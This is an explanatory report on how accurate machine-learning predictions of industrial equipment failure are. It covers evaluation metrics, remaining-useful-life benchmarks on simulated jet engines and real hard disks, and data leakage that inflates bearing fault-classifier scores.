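# How reliable are machine-learning predictions of equipment failure in safety-critical factories, and what goes wrong when operators trust them

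## What does a failure prediction tell a plant, and how is its accuracy measured?

Predictive maintenance means measuring a machine while it runs, estimating from the measurements whether it is heading for a failure, and scheduling repairs accordingly. Factories, refineries and power plants use it mostly on equipment with moving parts, such as pumps, motors, compressors and turbines. For decades, engineers made these estimates with a vibration meter and a chart of limits. Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from recorded sensor data instead of following rules that engineers wrote, now make some of them.

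When a water pump fails, a plant may lose an afternoon's output, but if the same pump is moving hot solvent, the solvent can leak and catch fire. Anyone who relies on a model to predict such failures needs to know what its predictions mean and how often they are correct. The term "failure prediction" covers several quite different kinds of prediction.

### When to repair

A plant can wait for a machine to break, replace parts on a schedule, or act on a prediction.

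Repairing equipment only after it breaks down, called corrective or reactive maintenance, is still very common. *From Corrective and Preventive Maintenance to Prognostics* (Apeiranthitis, Drosos and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly 40–50% of maintenance activity in many industries. NASA's *RCM Guide*, a 2008 handbook on maintaining the agency's buildings and ground equipment, accepts this approach for some equipment, provided it is chosen deliberately. A cheap fan with a spare on the shelf is a reasonable candidate.

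Scheduled replacement works if parts wear out at a predictable age, but many don't. The NASA guide shows the lives of thirty identical ball bearings run to failure on test machines. Their lives varied so widely that the guide rules out any effective time-based strategy for them. Replacing all the bearings before the weakest one failed would waste most of the life of the strong ones, and replacing them later would let the weak ones fail in service. Schedules still make sense where failure is related to age, and NASA lists abrasive, erosive and corrosive wear as examples.

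Under a prediction-based policy, a plant schedules repairs according to the condition of each machine. Some engineers use "condition-based maintenance" for acting when a current reading crosses a preset limit, and "predictive" only for acting on an estimate about the future.

The evidence that predictive maintenance pays is suggestive at best. Thomas and Weiss (2021), in *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, analysed survey answers from 71 US manufacturers. The half that relied less on reactive repair had 52.7% less unplanned downtime than the other half. Among the plants that relied less on reactive repair, those that relied most on prediction had 18.5% less downtime than those that relied on schedules, but they spent about three times as much on maintenance relative to their shipments and lost more sales to delays. Thomas and Weiss suspect that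 firms with the most delay-sensitive customers are more likely to adopt prediction. They ask readers to treat the comparisons as anecdotal, which seems right because splitting 71 manufacturers twice leaves small groups.

### One bearing, from sensor to work order

Suppose a small pit has formed on the outer race (the ring surrounding the balls) of a pump bearing. Each ball that crosses the pit causes a tiny knock. An accelerometer on the bearing housing records the knocks along with the rest of the pump's vibration, and a second sensor records temperature.

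One temperature reading every half minute may be enough, but bearing vibration changes much faster. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025) gives 10 to 50 kHz as the typical range for bearing vibration signals. Even at 10,000 readings a second, an hour of monitoring produces 36 million readings. Software therefore divides the record into time windows and reduces each window to a few numbers. These commonly include the root mean square (RMS), which measures the overall strength of the vibration, and kurtosis, which rises when the signal contains rare, sharp spikes such as knocks.

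*Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) describes a much larger version of the same step, in a model built for 72 production machines in nine plants. For each hour and each of 81 sensor channels, a neural network estimates four quantiles (levels below which a given share of the readings should fall), so an hour of machine behaviour becomes 324 numbers. The researchers chose quantiles because early damage may make the spread of readings wider or lopsided while barely changing the average.

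A model then turns the numbers into a score, often using many windows at once. The model built by Poland and colleagues, for example, takes in 720 consecutive hours (30 days) of data. The software compares the score with a threshold and raises a warning if the score is higher. ISO 13374-2, a standard for condition-monitoring software (ISO, 2007), divides this process into six blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advisory generation.

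After that, people take over. Herrmann, a researcher on work design at the University of Bochum, interviewed staff at a German carmaker's chassis plant while it was introducing such a system, which then ran on hand-written threshold rules. Herrmann (2026) reports in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that the plant operator received the warning, inspected the machine in person, decided whether the warning mattered and, if it did, negotiated a repair slot and consulted specialists. The operator also recorded what happened so that colleagues could later adjust the thresholds. False warnings were so frequent during testing that operators began pooling warnings and ranking them by urgency.

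Herrmann's other case is a pump manufacturer that monitors its customers' pumps. It uses both fixed rules and a machine-learning outlier detector, because the detector can catch problems for which nobody has written a rule. Once technicians and data analysts understand why the detector flagged something, they add a rule for it. Staff assumed that many outliers would turn out to be harmless, and in the workflow Herrmann derives from their practice, a suspected problem can lead to a repair, preparations for one, or no action. So whether the pitted bearing gets a work order depends on the threshold someone chose and on a person checking the machine.

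### Four outputs, four questions

The score in that chain can mean different things. An anomaly score indicates whether the machine is behaving unusually now. A fault class identifies which fault, if any, the signal shows. A fault forecast predicts whether a fault will occur within a set period, such as 30 days. Remaining useful life (RUL) is the time left until the machine can no longer do its job, which Apeiranthitis and colleagues write as the time of end of life minus the current time. For the pitted bearing, the outputs on a given Monday might be "unusual", "outer-race defect", "no fault within 30 days" and "41 days". All four could be correct, but a manager who saw only the forecast would believe that nothing was wrong with the pump.

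An anomaly detector usually needs no examples of failure. One popular type uses an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on windows from healthy running, adjusting the network until the rebuilt windows match the originals as closely as possible. The narrow layer has room only for the patterns that healthy windows share, so the network rebuilds a window with unfamiliar patterns badly. The anomaly score is the size of the error, typically the sum of squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, and the threshold might be the level that 99% of healthy windows stay under. A high score means that the window is unfamiliar, not necessarily that the machine is faulty, because a new product or a heatwave can also raise the score. If a faulty machine slipped into the "healthy" training data,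 the detector treats its fault as normal. *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025), which includes an autoencoder among its detectors, notes that simpler detectors using features such as RMS and kurtosis match or beat deep learning in many industrial uses.

Fault classifiers need labelled examples of each fault. For bearings, the usual classes are defects of the inner race, the outer race, the rolling elements and the cage that keeps them apart. A classifier trained on these has no label for any other fault, so it will normally assign one of the labels it has, possibly "healthy".

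The fault forecast also needs labels, which depend on what counts as a fault. Poland and colleagues treated a fault as confirmed when at least two of the operator's log, the machine controller's fault codes and the maintenance file agreed. They labelled each 30-day stretch of data "yes" if a confirmed fault followed within the forecast period, and "no" otherwise.

An RUL regressor is a model that outputs a number of hours or cycles. It learns from run-to-failure records, which are sensor data that follow a machine from healthy operation until it fails. If a bearing failed at hour 1,000, the window of data ending at hour 400 gets the target 600, and the window ending at hour 990 gets the target 10. Engineers repeat this for many bearings and train the model to reduce the average squared difference between its output and the target. Because a new bearing shows no measurable wear, they often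 cap the target at some maximum so that the model isn't trained to distinguish 900 remaining hours from 800 when the signals are the same.

Poland and colleagues point out that a live production fleet has hardly any run-to-failure records, because its owners repair machines before they fail. They cite this as a limitation of RUL methods when explaining why they chose a yes-or-no forecast. However, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, find that Bayesian filters, which update a running estimate of damage with each new reading, can work without such records, though they adapt poorly when operating conditions vary.

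### How early is early enough

In maintenance engineering, the P–F interval is the time from when a developing fault becomes detectable (P, for potential failure) to when the machine stops doing its job (F, for functional failure). Its length depends on what the plant measures. In an illustrative example from the trade site Maintenance World, a bearing shows unusual vibration about six months before failure, detectable ultrasound at three months and extra heat at one month.

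How early a warning comes depends just as much on how the software analyzes the measurement. The instrument maker Brüel & Kjær warns that a bearing's overall vibration often rises only in the final stages of failure, so a plant that tracks only that figure gets its warning late. With the same kind of sensor, comparing the vibration spectrum band by band shows the defect earlier.

How much warning a plant needs depends on what it has to do before the failure. To arrange a repair, somebody must confirm the fault, order the part, book a crew and agree a stoppage with production. If the replacement bearing takes three weeks to arrive, the heat warning leaves about a week to spare. Poland and colleagues chose 30 days because their nine plants belong to one organisation, which has to move production and spare parts between sites, and those decisions take weeks. A warning two days ahead would be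 nearly useless for that, but it could still do a great deal to protect people standing next to the pump, because two days is ample time to shut it down in an orderly way.

A prediction that a machine will fail within 30 days counts as correct whether the fault comes on day 29 or in an hour, so 30 days is not a guaranteed lead time. A model can therefore score well even if its warnings come too late to order parts, and this won't be visible unless the evaluation also reports how far ahead the first warning came.

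### Saving money and preventing harm

The NASA guide describes two identical exhaust fans, one that ventilates a restroom and one that clears smoke from a building during a fire. The same model could give both fans the same score, but a missed fault would mean stale air in the restroom and possibly deaths in the fire. For this reason, NASA ranks safety and security above cost and chooses the maintenance approach by the consequence of failure. Draft EU guidelines on high-risk AI similarly separate safety functions from optimisation and quality control, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

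Most failure predictions are used to save money. They give a planner days or weeks of notice, and the planner may ignore them. A safety instrumented function protects against the dangerous event itself. It is an independent automatic protection, such as a trip that stops the pump when pressure gets too high. It has its own sensor, logic, and valve or switch, and it acts within seconds. Safety standards set a required probability that it will work when needed. Good predictions reduce how often the plant needs the trip, but a missed failure should not affect the trip's ability to act.

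That separation can erode unnoticed. If a plant starts to skip a scheduled inspection because the model shows a healthy pump, the prediction now affects safety, however the vendor describes the software. The trip also needs its own checks. NASA describes "failure-finding" tasks for hidden functions that have failed without any outward sign. A stuck trip valve is one example, since nothing looks wrong until the plant needs it, and vibration data from the pump would not reveal the fault.

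### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Engineers grade an RUL estimate by how many hours or cycles it is off. The other outputs end in a flag or no flag, so engineers grade them by counting correct and incorrect results. Here is an invented example of one model at two thresholds, using 200 cases, of which 20 have a real fault and 180 are healthy.

| Threshold | Faults flagged | Faults missed | Healthy cases flagged | Healthy cases passed |
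|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 8 | 9 | 171 |
| Low | 18 | 2 | 36 | 144 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the model flags, which is 12 of 20, or 60%, at the high threshold. The miss rate is the share it doesn't flag, 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that it wrongly flags, 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real fault, 12 of 21, or 57%. An operator who checks every alarm will find fewer real faults per check as faults get rarer, because precision drops even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

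At the low threshold, recall rises to 90% and the miss rate falls to 10%, but the false-alarm rate is 20% and only 18 of 54 alarms, a third, point to a fault. Both rows use the same model. Lowering a threshold can only add alarms, so it never increases misses or reduces false alarms. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, does not show this tradeoff. It is 91.5% at the high threshold and 81% at the low one, while a model that never raised an alarm would get 90%.

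The number of alarms can depend heavily on how the threshold is set. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) compares fixed engineering limits with limits at the 95th percentile of the pump's own readings. The fixed vibration limit of 5.0 mm/s produced no alerts, while the percentile limit of 1.64 mm/s produced 37. Temperature alerts rose from 0 to 36 and flow alerts from 0 to 37. The percentile counts are nearly identical because a 95th-percentile limit flags about one reading in twenty, whether the pump is healthy or not. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025) sets its early-warning limits the same way. Many of its vibration warnings coincided with brief increases in load, and its temperature warnings clustered in warmer periods.

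To compare models without committing to one threshold, engineers vary it from the highest score to the lowest and plot recall against the false-alarm rate at each setting. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The invented model has 60% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% recall at a 20% false-alarm rate. Joining these points to each other and to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUROC or ROC-AUC) of about 0.89. The area runs from 0.5 for random scores to 1 for perfect separation, and equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A high AUROC doesn't determine where the plant should set the threshold or how many false alarms a day to expect at that setting.

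Poland and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.820 for predicting faults within 30 days on 15 machines that the model never saw in training, with 80.18% recall, 81.82% precision and 82.39% accuracy. A fault followed within 30 days in 27.3% of their test windows. If recall and precision both described the fault class at that share, accuracy would have to be about 90%, so at least one of the figures must be averaged differently or calculated on a different set of cases. The counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would resolve the discrepancy.

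They also depend on whether windows or faults are counted. The 30-day windows of data move forward one hour at a time, so a single fault can turn up to 720 of them into a "yes". Recall of 80% over windows might mean that the model flagged every fault for most of the preceding month, or that it flagged four faults in five for the whole month and gave no warning of the fifth.

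## How accurate are predictions of remaining useful life?

Researchers can check a prediction of remaining useful life only if they know when the machine failed. Plants rarely find out because they repair machines before failure, so most published accuracy scores come from jet engines simulated by NASA. On those engines, good models in 2026 are typically off by about 10 to 15 flights. That error can change by several flights depending on how researchers prepare the data, and the same models do much worse on real hard disks.

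### Engines that fail in a simulator

C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) is NASA's computer model of a large turbofan, the kind of jet engine that powers airliners. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) used it to simulate engine wear. Each simulated engine starts with a random amount of deterioration, then loses flow and efficiency at an exponential rate until the smallest of several operating margins reaches zero, which counts as failure.

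The data has one row per flight (a "cycle"), with 21 noisy sensor readings and three settings that describe the flying conditions. The training records run to failure, after 128 to 543 flights. The test records stop before failure, some after only 19 flights and one after 486, according to Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*. The model must estimate how many flights each test engine had left, and researchers usually score one estimate per engine. No test engine appears in the training files, so overlapping windows from one engine can't end up in both the training and test data, as they can in many tests of fault classifiers.

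The public data come in four sets, FD001 to FD004, with 709 training engines and 707 test engines in total. The engines in FD001 and FD003 fly under a single operating condition, while those in FD002 and FD004 switch between six. FD001 and FD002 have one fault mode, and FD003 and FD004 have two.

Simulated jet engines, in a dataset called C-MAPSS, became the standard test because better data was scarce. *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) explains that real records often show a fault at various stages but seldom continue until failure. Many machines in service lack the right sensors, and owners often can't share the data they do record. The simulated data was downloaded over seven thousand times in five years. Of the 40 publications reviewed, 22 used FD001, the simplest set, and only 11 used the full training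 and test sets as intended. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Hakyemez and Gökhan, 2026), which discusses predictive maintenance in general, still describes the field as relying mainly on C-MAPSS.

The successor, N-CMAPSS, is more realistic. Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset Under Real Flight Conditions*, fed the simulator data from flights recorded on a commercial jet and made the wear depend on how each engine had flown. The data cover climb, cruise and descent, with one reading per second. The file they document has 6.5 million rows from only nine engines, six for training and three for testing. The engines lasted between 59 and 89 flights. Two of the three test engines fly shorter and lower routes than the training engines.

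In *CruiseBench*, Cheng and Miao (2026) count 7,473 flights in the nine N-CMAPSS files they could open. That is roughly a hundred engines, if the others last about as long as the nine documented ones. But eight of the fifteen earlier studies they list used only the file with nine engines. Under that file's standard split, those studies' results rest on three test engines, even though the engines produced millions of rows of data.

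### Measuring how far off an estimate is

Let d be the predicted RUL minus the true RUL. If d is positive, the estimate is late, meaning that the machine fails before the predicted date. If d is negative, the estimate is early. The usual measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is roughly the typical error in a set of predictions, with extra weight on large errors, and is in the same units as the remaining useful life (RUL). Squaring removes the sign of each error, so RMSE treats predicting a failure too late the same as predicting it too early when the errors are equally large.

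The NASA score, which the 2008 work on C-MAPSS introduced, does distinguish them. Each estimate adds a penalty to a total, and lower totals are better:

- late estimate (d ≥ 0): exp(d/10) − 1
- early estimate (d < 0): exp(−d/13) − 1

Suppose one model says that a pump has 70 cycles left and another says 30, when the truth is 50. Both contribute 400 to the sum of squares in the RMSE. Under the NASA score, the late estimate adds exp(2) − 1, or about 6.4, and the early one adds exp(20/13) − 1, or about 3.7. (The direction is easy to mix up. Hakyemez and Gökhan's text calls underestimates "late", although their formula correctly penalises overestimates more.)

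The score treats being 20 cycles late as about 1.7 times as bad as being 20 cycles early. For a dangerous failure, this ratio makes little sense. Replacing a pump seal 20 cycles early wastes 20 cycles of seal life, while an estimate that is 20 cycles late could mean that the seal fails and leaks hot solvent before the scheduled repair. The formula includes nothing about the machine or its surroundings, so its constants, 10 and 13, can't represent the consequences of an error. The ratio also changes with the size of the error. It is about 1.3 for tiny errors and 3.2 for errors of 50 cycles.

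The score also does not account for how close the machine is to failure. Predicting 120 cycles when 100 remain adds a penalty of 6.4, and so does predicting 25 when 5 remain. In the first case, there is still plenty of time to correct the estimate with later readings.

Penalties in the NASA score grow exponentially, so a few very late estimates can dominate the total. Gupta's *Auditing Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS Remaining Useful Life Evaluation* compared two ways of scaling the sensor data and found that one gave much better NASA scores. On FD002, 5% of the engine-by-engine comparisons accounted for 89.5% of the improvement. This sensitivity is arguably useful if operators fear very late estimates, but it means that the ranking of two models can depend on a handful of engines. The score is also a sum over engines, so totals from test sets of 100 and 259 engines aren't comparable.

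Selecting models by the NASA score does not reliably make them cautious either. Hakyemez and Gökhan chose model settings by the NASA score in one set of runs and by ordinary accuracy in another. On FD002, the settings chosen by the NASA score had a worse NASA score on the test engines, 960 against 796. They also measured the gap between the shares of early and late estimates, and treated a smaller gap as better. Their preferred method reduced it from about 9 percentage points to 6. But a model with no gap is late about half the time, and people working near the machine would want fewer late estimates than that.

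A plant can instead subtract a safety margin from every estimate. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero with an RMSE of 12 cycles, subtracting 37 cycles would leave about one estimate in a thousand late. A test on 100 engines is too small to check that rate.

The α–λ test comes closer to what a planner needs. It checks whether the estimate is within a fraction α of the true RUL at a chosen time, which is a fraction λ of the way from the first prediction to the failure. Suppose the first prediction comes at cycle 100 and the machine fails at cycle 200. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the check happens at cycle 150, when 50 cycles remain, and the estimate passes if it is between 40 and 60. With λ = 0.9, 10 cycles remain and the estimate must be between 8 and 12. The permitted error shrinks as the failure approaches. If the model outputs a probability distribution instead of one number,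 the tester can require that enough of the probability lies inside the permitted range.

### Caps and other choices that move the score

On C-MAPSS, engineers usually cap the target for remaining useful life at about 125 cycles, so an engine with 200 cycles left gets the same target as one with 130. Hakyemez and Gökhan report that 39% to 49% of their C-MAPSS training records sit exactly at the cap. A large part of the task is therefore to recognise healthy engines and predict the cap for them.

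The cap's effect on the score depends on whether the test labels are capped too. A model trained with a cap of 100 learns not to predict much above 100, so it will be off by about 60 on a test engine with 160 flights left. If the test labels are also capped at 100, the same prediction counts as correct. Gupta capped only the training targets, and ran 1,080 training runs with caps of 100, 125 and 150, several window lengths and three types of neural network. The choice of cap explained 55.9% of the variation in RMSE between set-ups on FD002 and 37.8% on FD004.

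Scaling matters about as much, because a temperature that is normal at one altitude can be a warning sign at another. Gupta found that scaling each reading against others from the same operating condition reduced RMSE by an average of 4.4 cycles on FD002 and 7.4 on FD004, with improvements in all 90 matched comparisons on each dataset. Many papers introduce new models that achieve much smaller gains.

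Cheng and Miao's CruiseBench shows the same sensitivity on N-CMAPSS. This fixed test procedure uses only the cruise part of each flight, takes windows of 256 consecutive seconds, and sets a separate cap for each file, between 28 and 43 cycles. Of the four standard neural networks they tested, TSMixer performed best, with an average RMSE of 3.46 cycles.

TSMixer's average error on N-CMAPSS is far lower than the 12 cycles reported on C-MAPSS, but the caps on remaining life are also much lower. Over the nine N-CMAPSS files, its average error is 4.56 cycles with caps of 33 to 52 cycles, and 2.98 with caps of 25 to 38. Both errors are about a tenth of the average cap, as is an error of 12 cycles under a cap of 125. The lower error is therefore no evidence that N-CMAPSS is easier or that the models have improved.

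Which model is most accurate can depend on the stages of flight in the data. In Cheng and Miao's tests on cruise data, TSMixer scored better than a temporal convolutional network (TCN), 3.46 to 3.89 (lower is better). When they included climb and descent, the TCN was slightly better, 2.95 to 3.00. They warn against ranking results from the two set-ups together, because the full flights also supplied about four times as many training windows.

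To save computing time, many researchers keep only some of the readings. The studies that Cheng and Miao list keep anywhere from every reading to one in a thousand. Keeping one in ten makes a 256-reading window span ten times as long, so a 2,560-second cruise yields one window instead of the 231 that come from sliding a full-rate window along in steps of ten readings. When the number of windows was roughly matched, the full-rate version had an average RMSE of 3.69, against 3.85 for the one-in-ten version, and did better on five of the nine files. This effect is small compared with that of the cap.

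The errors in CruiseBench all look a little too small because Cheng and Miao report the lowest test error each run reached at any point in training. A plant could not choose when to stop training this way, because it would not know the true remaining life of its equipment.

### The best results of 2026

Dimidov and Frank (2026), in *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, report that predicting the average RUL for every engine in FD001 gives an RMSE of 42.0. They quote 14.5 for an LSTM, a neural network that reads a record step by step and keeps a running memory. They also showed Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro plots of each engine's sensor readings next to those of similar training engines. Its RMSE was 22.7, much better than predicting the average but clearly worse than the LSTM.

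Hakyemez and Gökhan tested five types of model on all four C-MAPSS sets and on real hard disks. The table shows the most accurate type for each dataset, with results averaged over three ways of choosing the model's settings. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. R² is the share of the variation in true RUL that the model accounts for, so always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect estimates give 1.

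| Test set | Machines in the test | Best model | RMSE | R² | Estimates within 20% of true RUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 (1 condition, 1 fault mode) | 100 | XGBoost | 11.6 flights | 0.92 | 75% |
| FD002 (6 conditions, 1 fault mode) | 259 | XGBoost | 12.8 flights | 0.91 | 69% |
| FD003 (1 condition, 2 fault modes) | 100 | XGBoost | 11.9 flights | 0.91 | 71% |
| FD004 (6 conditions, 2 fault modes) | 248 | LSTM | 14.2 flights | 0.89 | 63% |
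| Real hard disks | 488 | XGBoost | 12.4 days | 0.30 | 23% |

Hossain and colleagues combined the outputs of four neural networks with XGBoost and report lower errors, 9.99 on FD001 and 8.61 on FD003. They present these as improvements of 10% and 22% on the best earlier model in their comparison, but their own literature survey cites an error of 7.95 on FD003, so it is doubtful that 8.61 is a record. Their comparison also includes a "simple ageing model" with an error of 16.8 on FD001, so the much more complex combined model reduces the error by only about seven flights.

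Even the lead over XGBoost may not be real. A model's RMSE and R² together determine the standard deviation of the true RULs. Hossain and colleagues' figures for FD001 imply about 31 flights and Hakyemez and Gökhan's about 40, although both papers describe the same 100 test engines. Either the labels or the set of engines must have differed, and a low RMSE is easier to get when the true RULs vary less. XGBoost's R², which corrects for that variation, is slightly higher, at 0.916 against 0.899.

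Chance also affects RMSE. With 100 test engines and normally distributed errors, an RMSE of 12 flights has a sampling uncertainty of about 0.85 flights either way, so a gap of one flight between two papers is weak evidence about which model would do better on the next hundred engines. Real fleets often have fewer machines. The 2025 competition of the Prognostics and Health Management Society gave teams data from four engines and asked them to predict how many flights remained before three kinds of maintenance, according to MathWorks' *Winning a predictive maintenance data challenge with engineering expertise* (2025).

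For safety, the error that matters is the one shortly before failure, and a single RMSE doesn't show how large that error is. If estimates are off by 3 flights on half the engines and 17 on the other half, the RMSE is about 12 whether the engines close to failure have the small errors or the large ones. The share of estimates within 20% of the true value has a similar weakness. For a healthy engine with a capped RUL of 125 flights, any estimate from 100 to 150 counts as accurate, while an engine with 10 flights left needs an estimate between 8 and 12.

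*Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of an LSTM for combat aircraft engines, reports an RMSE of 13.28 on FD001 and 15.71 on FD004. When its FD001 test engines are ordered by true RUL, the estimates follow the truth closely where little life remains and scatter more for healthier engines, as one would expect if wear gets easier to see as it gets worse. The error and the share of late estimates for engines with, say, fewer than 30 flights left would be more useful, and researchers could calculate both from results they already have.

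### From simulated engines to real machines

The hard disks in the last row of the table come from the data centres of Backblaze, a cloud-storage company. They are not factory equipment, but their failures were real. Hakyemez and Gökhan used daily self-monitoring readings, such as temperature and the number of damaged sectors, from 2,444 drives that failed during the first three quarters of 2024. They trained on 1,956 drives, tested on the other 488 and capped the RUL at 60 days.

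The RMSE of 12.4 days is similar in size to the C-MAPSS figures, but remaining life here is measured on a scale of only 60 days. The best type of model accounted for 30% of the variation in remaining life, and fewer than one estimate in four was within 20% of the true value. When the settings were chosen specifically for R², the average R² over the five model types rose to about 0.34. Those runs also had the highest RMSE, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed set of test labels. The exact figures should therefore be treated with some caution, but the drop in R² from about 0.9 is too large for that to matter.

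The test was also easier than real use. Hakyemez and Gökhan included only drives that failed during the period covered, whereas a data centre's model would also have to handle many drives that are not about to fail.

They attribute the poor results to noisier signals, less predictable wear and more varied causes of failure. The simulated engines, by contrast, all wear according to the same kind of exponential law, from one or two faults, with a reading for every flight. *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations* (2026) artificially adds irregular sampling to both C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS to bring them closer to industrial conditions.

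None of these scores comes from a pump, a bearing, a filter or a power-plant turbine. Hakyemez and Gökhan name manufacturing and energy among the fields where their comparison still needs to be run. Where a factory machine would fall between 0.9 and 0.3 probably depends on how it fails. A filter that clogs steadily, with a pressure drop a sensor can track, resembles a simulated engine. A motor whose insulation breaks down with little warning is more like a hard disk. Bearings may be somewhere in between, since their lives vary widely but a growing pit produces a signal.

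Two reviews suggest that models predict less accurately when they are used in a new setting. Gazali et al. (2025), in *State-of-the-art artificial intelligence approaches for anomaly detection and remaining useful life prediction*, single out current models' limited ability to generalise across types of equipment and operating conditions. Salinas-Camus and colleagues found that machine-learning models are accurate but adapt poorly to varying conditions, and that many of the papers proposing them don't report how uncertain each estimate is. Gupta warns that treating a score on the C-MAPSS benchmark as proof that a model is ready to guide real maintenance decisions could create safety risks.

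A plant that wants its own accuracy figure has few records that run to failure, because most stop at a repair. The same shortage made the simulator popular. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can learn from these incomplete records. While a machine keeps running, its remaining life should fall by one cycle with each cycle that passes, so the model can learn from a record even if it contains no failure. When complete records were scarce, this improved RUL estimates over the same network trained in the ordinary way, but the tests used only C-MAPSS and another simulation. A plant would still need machines with known failure times to check the model's estimates.

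## Why do fault detectors with near-perfect test scores fail on machines they have not seen?

Published fault classifiers for bearings often score above 99%. In most of the tests behind those scores, the same physical bearings appear in both the training and the test data, so a model can do well by recognising a bearing whose fault it has already learned. On bearings it was not trained on, the same model can do little better than guess.

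### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

For example, researchers might take a bearing with a pit on its outer race, mount it on a test rig, and record ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. Cutting the recordings into one-second windows gives 40 windows, all labelled "outer-race fault". They do the same with other bearings, then shuffle all the windows and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. About 32 windows from the pitted bearing end up in the training set and about 8 in the test set.

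Those 8 windows share more than the pit with the other 32. *When Labels Are Scarce* (Mallick and Choi, 2026) points out that windows from one recording also share a component, a mounting and an operating condition. Because the bearing has only one label, the model can get all 8 test windows right by associating that label with the sound of this bearing on this rig, without learning what a pit sounds like. This is a form of data leakage, because information about the test cases has reached the model during training.

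Many researchers hold out an operating condition instead of shuffling windows, training on three loads and testing on the fourth. The same pitted bearing still appears in both the training and test data, so a good score only shows that the model can diagnose a bearing at a new load after learning its fault at three others. Loads do change in a plant, but plants rarely need this ability because they normally replace a bearing once somebody has confirmed a fault.

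A machine-wise split, or "bearing-wise split" in papers about bearings, removes the shortcut by putting all recordings from one bearing in either the training set or the test set.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) checked how 18 papers from 2025 had split their data. Eight split it at random, nine held out an operating condition, and one didn't explain its split. Reported scores ranged from just over 94% to 100%, with five papers reporting exactly 100%. Ten of the papers were drawn at random from one journal and the other eight came from elsewhere, so the exact proportions don't mean much. Older counts are similar, though. Vieira and colleagues cite *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues, 2024), which found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers.

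### A score above the theoretical limit

To isolate the mechanism, Vieira and colleagues generated synthetic data for 48 bearings, half healthy and half faulty, with 40 samples from each. Every sample is a list of 51 numbers. Three of them depend on whether the bearing is faulty, averaging 0 for healthy bearings and 1.5 for faulty ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The other 48 only identify the bearing, and each corresponds to one bearing and is around 8 in that bearing's samples.

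The identity numbers are useless for a new bearing, so the best possible method is to average the three fault numbers and flag the sample if the result is above 0.75, halfway between the group centres of 0 and 1.5. This average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, which puts the threshold 1.3 standard deviations from each centre. The method therefore classifies 90.3% of samples from unseen bearings correctly.

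Logistic regression, which gives each of the 51 numbers a weight, scored above 90.3% when the test samples came from its training bearings. The identity numbers must have supplied the extra correct answers. A small decision tree was less able to memorise bearings because it can check at most three numbers per sample. The tree did better on unseen bearings when trained on four or more, so an engineer who chose between the two using the leaky test would have picked the worse model.

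### One trained model, several test sets

Earlier studies had found that accuracy dropped from near 100% to roughly 40–60% on unseen bearings. But holding bearings out of training also leaves fewer to learn from, which could lower accuracy even without leakage. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by training each model once and changing only the test data.

They used three public collections of bearing recordings, from the University of Ottawa, Paderborn University and Case Western Reserve University. On the Paderborn data, for example, they trained a neural network on the first three quarters of each recording from three of the four operating conditions. They then tested it on the last quarter of those recordings, on the same bearings in the fourth condition, and on bearings it had never seen. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the fault types, for models that used the frequency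 spectrum of the vibration.

| Test data | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused part of the training recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training bearings, new load or fault severity | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Bearings not in the training data | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the Paderborn bearing dataset, a smaller training set can't explain the drop from 0.92 to 0.61, because both scores come from the same model. With the raw waveform as input, the AUROC on unseen bearings was 0.54, barely better than guessing. It was 1.00 on repeat recordings of the training bearings under the same conditions, which some researchers treat as new data.

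The gap on the Ottawa data is much smaller, probably for two reasons. Ottawa's researchers recorded each bearing when it was healthy, then with a weak fault, then with a strong one, so recognising the bearing is not enough to determine the label. Also, at most a third of the recordings in the leaky test came from bearings in the training set.

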